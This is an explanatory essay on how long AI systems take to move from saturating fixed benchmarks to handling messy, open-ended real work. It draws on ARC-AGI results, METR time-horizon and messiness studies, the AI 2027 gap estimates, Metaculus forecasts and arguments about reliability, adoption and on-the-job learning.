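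None of the projects included a person working under the same conditions as the agents. The human teams spent months on their papers and used far more computing time, so we don't know how many good researchers could have written an acceptable paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not to their number. This is good reason to think that more time alone wouldn't have made the papers acceptable. But to measure how far the agents fell short of people, someone would have to give several researchers the same question, budget and deadline, and have the reviewers judge all the papers without knowing which ones the agents had written.

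## Which abilities arrive first, and how long the others take

Reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents in 2026, although the agents had handled the engineering well. Results like this suggest that AI systems generally first master tasks that someone can specify and score in advance, and only later cope with settings where conditions change or nobody has stated the goal. If this order is reliable and the delay is steady, we could use today's benchmark scores to predict roughly what agents will be able to do at work in a year or two.

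### Measuring a lag

The lag is the time between AI systems reaching some level on a fixed test and reaching a comparable level in a changing or unfamiliar setting. It depends heavily on the level chosen. The table gives the lag between the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games at two levels, with separate figures for two harnesses at the higher level.

| Level | Puzzles | Games | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
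| 30% | December 2025 or earlier | 24 July 2026 | About seven months or more |
| 90%, Provider Adapter harness | 9 July 2026 or earlier | 3 September 2026 | Eight weeks or more |
| 90%, Standard harness | 9 July 2026 or earlier | GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7% in September | Not over in September |

Equal percentages also don't mean equal ability on these tests, because only the game scores penalise extra moves.

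One way to avoid this problem is to use human performance as the level in both settings, but people aren't equally good at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with ordinary chess programs. If people are poor at chess and excellent at walking, a machine has to achieve much more to match them at walking. A lag measured against people therefore partly reflects which skills people are good at.

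### Games before exams

Machines mastered games with opponents before they passed broad written exams. If the order depended on whether the task stays fixed, the exams should have come first.

| Task | Changes during the task | Cheap repetition with a clear score | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Opponent's moves | Yes | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Atari games | Continuous action | Yes | One learning method matched people on many games by 2015 |
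| Go | Opponent's moves | Yes | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| StarCraft II | Continuous battle, partly hidden | Yes | AlphaStar reached the top human league in 2019 |
| Broad written exams | None | Not at first | GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in 2023 |

In 2020, a year after AlphaStar's success, the language model GPT-3 answered only about 44% of MMLU's questions correctly. Guessing would have given 25%.

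Ease of repetition better explains the early success at games. A program can quickly play many games against itself, and the rules determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Each AlphaStar agent accumulated up to 200 years of playing time in two weeks. Deep Blue didn't learn this way, but it also relied on an exact model of the game, which let it examine millions of possible continuations before each move.

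Language models learned to pass exams from the enormous amount of text that people had already written. Repetition doesn't explain their results, because no simulator could check whether an essay on contract law was right. For both games and exams, relevant training material was plentiful and easy to get.

These game programs show that changing environments aren't always harder for machines, but general-purpose models did succeed on exams first. The game programs were specialized. AlphaGo, for example, couldn't play Atari games. Among general-purpose models, GPT-4 did well on exams in 2023, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still getting stuck in Pokémon Red in 2025.

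The two explanations predict different results for freelance projects and drone racing. In the Remote Labor Index, nothing changed while the agents worked, but there was no easy and reliable way to score a design or an animation, and the agents failed on nearly every project. Drone racing is fast, physical and competitive, but a simulator can run any number of laps and time each one. In 2023, a drone that researchers at the University of Zurich had trained largely in simulation beat three human champions. Both cases suggest that easily repeated practice and clear scores explain the results better than an unchanging environment does.

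### Kitchens, roads and Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The kitchen may not change while the robot works, but a person would have to clean up any spills, and at two minutes per attempt, a single robot would need almost 19 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games.

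Many robots can practise at once, and simulating some of the attempts saves money. But simulators still reproduce liquids, cloth and cluttered drawers less accurately than board games. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot and planned for human operators to guide it remotely through chores it couldn't yet do.

Driving is dynamic and expensive to practise, but the hardest part may be checking that a self-driving system is safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its system is at least as safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, because a system with exactly the human rate would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without one. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take six years, and a major software change would cast doubt on whether the earlier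 miles still counted as evidence.

The date when machines learned to drive also depends on where they have to drive. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, and by 2025 it offered them in several US cities, but only within areas it had prepared for. Driving safely on almost any road is much harder.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that requires human supervision. METR treated the time between failures as the equivalent of a time horizon and found that it doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at the four-month doubling time that was typical of software tasks. Tesla's system doesn't represent all self-driving cars, but the comparison shows how much slower progress can be where trials are expensive and mistakes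 are dangerous.

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is an older explanation for this pattern. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are difficult for computers, while chess, which people find hard, turned out to be much easier for them. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which made people highly skilled at whatever their survival required. Those skills feel simple because we are born with them or learn them easily.

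This is compatible with the repetition explanation, since evolution amounted to an immense number of trials. But if physical skills come late mainly because they are so complex, progress should remain slow even with good simulators, whereas if they come late because practice is hard to get, better simulators and larger fleets of robots should speed it up. The racing drone supports the second explanation, though flying round a known course requires far less variety of movement than tidying a house.

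### Turning a gap into a lag

METR's study compared nine benchmarks as well as driving. In 2025, models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at a similar rate. If both horizons double every *d* days and one is *r* times as long as the other, the lag is

lag = d × log₂(r)

A time horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which gives a lag of about two years. METR also estimated the lag at about two years.

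The lag between two domains stays constant only if their doubling times are equal. If one domain doubles every four months and the other every 20, each further doubling adds 16 months to the lag. Forecasting the slower domain from a benchmark result would then require knowing both rates.

The delay in computer use had little to do with change in the environment. The tasks were short. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73% of those in the benchmark OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time scored just over 40%. OSWorld's creators traced three-quarters of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the similar results on WebArena, where an agent can read a web page's structure as text.

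These lags are rough estimates. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on software tasks. It also studied few domains with short horizons, and couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out.

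In some domains, a task's length hardly affects its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On METR's curve, the horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. Video length is a poor measure of how much work a question requires, because the answer may depend on only a few moments.

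### Do messy tasks improve more slowly?

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tests more directly whether progress is slower under realistic conditions. The researchers scored each of the longer tasks for "messiness", giving it one point for each of 16 properties it had. These included a dynamic environment, limited resources, mistakes that the agent can't undo and the need to coordinate in real time.

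Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. But performance improved equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves of the set.

A rise of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month, so each point of messiness set agents back by roughly six months. This suggests a steady lag. It matters a great deal whether messiness causes a fixed setback or slows progress. In the paper's example, which starts from the model o1 and its 39-minute horizon, models would reach a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years if the horizon doubled every 218 days. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, whereas halving the rate of progress would add 4.8 years.

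However, the tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on the same scale. If each point still meant a six-month delay, research would be about three to six years behind the average task in the set, but nothing in the data shows that this rate holds for such messy work. The benchmark also had hardly any short, messy tasks, and all the tasks were scored automatically. The study is good evidence that a little mess doesn't slow progress, but its results only weakly support conclusions about work with no clear score.

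The choice of factors may have biased the result too. The researchers picked factors they thought were hard for the models of the time, so the penalty for messiness could be smaller for later models with different weaknesses.

### Adding up the gaps

Some forecasters estimate the lag by listing what a benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They wanted to predict the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

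Lifland and Jurkovic began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with continuous scores. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts was counted. They defined saturation as 1.5, roughly the level of the best person on each task. A curve fitted to past record scores reached that level in 2026.

They then estimated how long it would take to get from saturation to a superhuman coder. Each step adds a requirement to all the earlier ones. The figures are median estimates in months, assuming the 2024 pace of progress, and the last column combines the views of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

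| Added requirement | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks in a small codebase | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
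| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simple totals understate the uncertainty, because any gap could be far longer than its median but can't be shorter than zero. Lifland's 80% interval for the third requirement runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The forecast used a lognormal distribution, whose long upper tail raises the average to about 21 months, although the median is six. The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, which shortened the predicted wait. Its median dates were 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

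The third requirement is closest to the difference between a fixed task and an open-ended one. Lifland estimated it from how much RE-Bench scores fell when an agent could no longer keep the best of several attempts. That drop reflects reliability, but not the difficulty of working out what a vague request means. Even forecasters who agreed on the method disagreed widely on how long this step would take. The FutureSearch estimate is three times as long as Lifland's and six times as long as Jurkovic's.

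*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* makes the same division explicit, roughly accepting the predicted date for saturating RE-Bench but arguing that an AI that does so might still be very far from doing a production engineer's job. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, and that new gaps usually appear once AI has crossed the known ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from real work, but concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess.

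The forecast has needed several corrections. In May 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2028 to 2030. In December, the team disclosed an error in how the code interpolated the speed-up from AI. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

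Nobody can yet check most of the gap estimates, because they run to a milestone that AI hasn't reached. The wider scenario has been more accurate than many sceptics expected. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Lifland works with, estimated that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. That assessment comes from the forecasters themselves and covers many measures other than the gaps. They now use a different model that doesn't add up a list of missing abilities.

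### Two milestones on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will appear. At the end of October 2025, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of October 2027, and the median for general AI was June 2033. By late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032. The gap between them shrank from five years and eight months to four years and two months, partly because forecasters moved the easier milestone later.

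The weaker milestone already includes an interactive environment, so this interval does not measure the lag between fixed tests and changing environments. A weakly general system has to pass a Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on school mathematics, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

The Turing test for general AI is harder. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, it lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also do well on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Much of the interval between the two milestones probably reflects expectations about robots. Both milestones consist of tasks specified in advance, and neither requires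 a system to run a business or choose a worthwhile research question.

### A short lag

The AI Futures Project makes one of the best-developed cases for a short lag. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

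The newer method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers' work instead of from a benchmark. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles their speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

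The result isn't very sensitive to the starting point. If AI currently made engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be about a year later. Forecasts based on company revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, although the same people chose the assumptions for all three.

The growth rate is less certain because it relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI had sped them up. Such estimates can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The AI Futures Project accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but points out that a constant exaggeration wouldn't create a false trend. That is right unless employees have exaggerated more as the models improved.

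The forecast concerns coding inside AI companies, where developers have plentiful data, fast tests and strong reasons to automate the work. Even if it is right, a short lag there wouldn't imply a short lag in nursing or shopkeeping. The dates also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, without deliberate pauses or new restrictions.

### A long lag from reliability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, but they call it a "normal technology" and reject the more extreme predictions. On this view, a long process follows the first successful demonstration. The system has to become dependable, companies have to reorganise their work around it, and regulators and customers have to accept it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings.

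Kapoor and colleagues' strongest evidence is that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. If agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, an employer who needs 99% success would wait about two years longer for agents to handle a given task than one who can accept 50%, even if the benchmark used exactly the right tasks.

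Slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean slow progress in ability. An agent might already be able to handle a hospital's billing while the hospital waits five years to replace its old software. Measuring the lag by the date of widespread use would then overestimate how long the agent took to become competent. That date is the right one for forecasting employment, but forecasting what a determined user could do with AI requires knowing when the agent became competent.

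### A missing ability to learn on the job

Others think current models lack something that more benchmark progress won't supply. In 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that training on human data was reaching its limits and that future agents would have to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable at work mostly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, whereas models retain little from one session to the next.

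Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that year that models did far better on tests than their economic effect would suggest. He thought one reason was that developers chose training tasks with the tests in mind. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may have a less successful career than one who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well.

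METR's original paper offers a little evidence about the value of experience, from several real tasks in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these tasks as the staff who maintained the code. Models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict, rather than the staff's. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took staff under five minutes, but models failed all 30 attempts.

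The models were early, and the sample was tiny. Still, at a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 5 to 18 equals about 10 to 18 months of progress. If knowing a project gave no more advantage than that, steady progress would overcome it fairly soon. The advantage may be much larger in jobs where people spend years learning and write down little of what they learn.

Saved notes could close part of the gap without a new learning method, as they did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace general intelligence as the field's goal, propose measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. In a workplace, a tester could give an agent the same job for six months and compare its first and last weeks on tasks of equal difficulty. If agents with good notes improved as fast as new employees, the missing ability would mostly be memory. If they stopped improving after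 a few days while people kept getting better, the date a model saturated a benchmark would be a poor guide to when it could replace an experienced employee.
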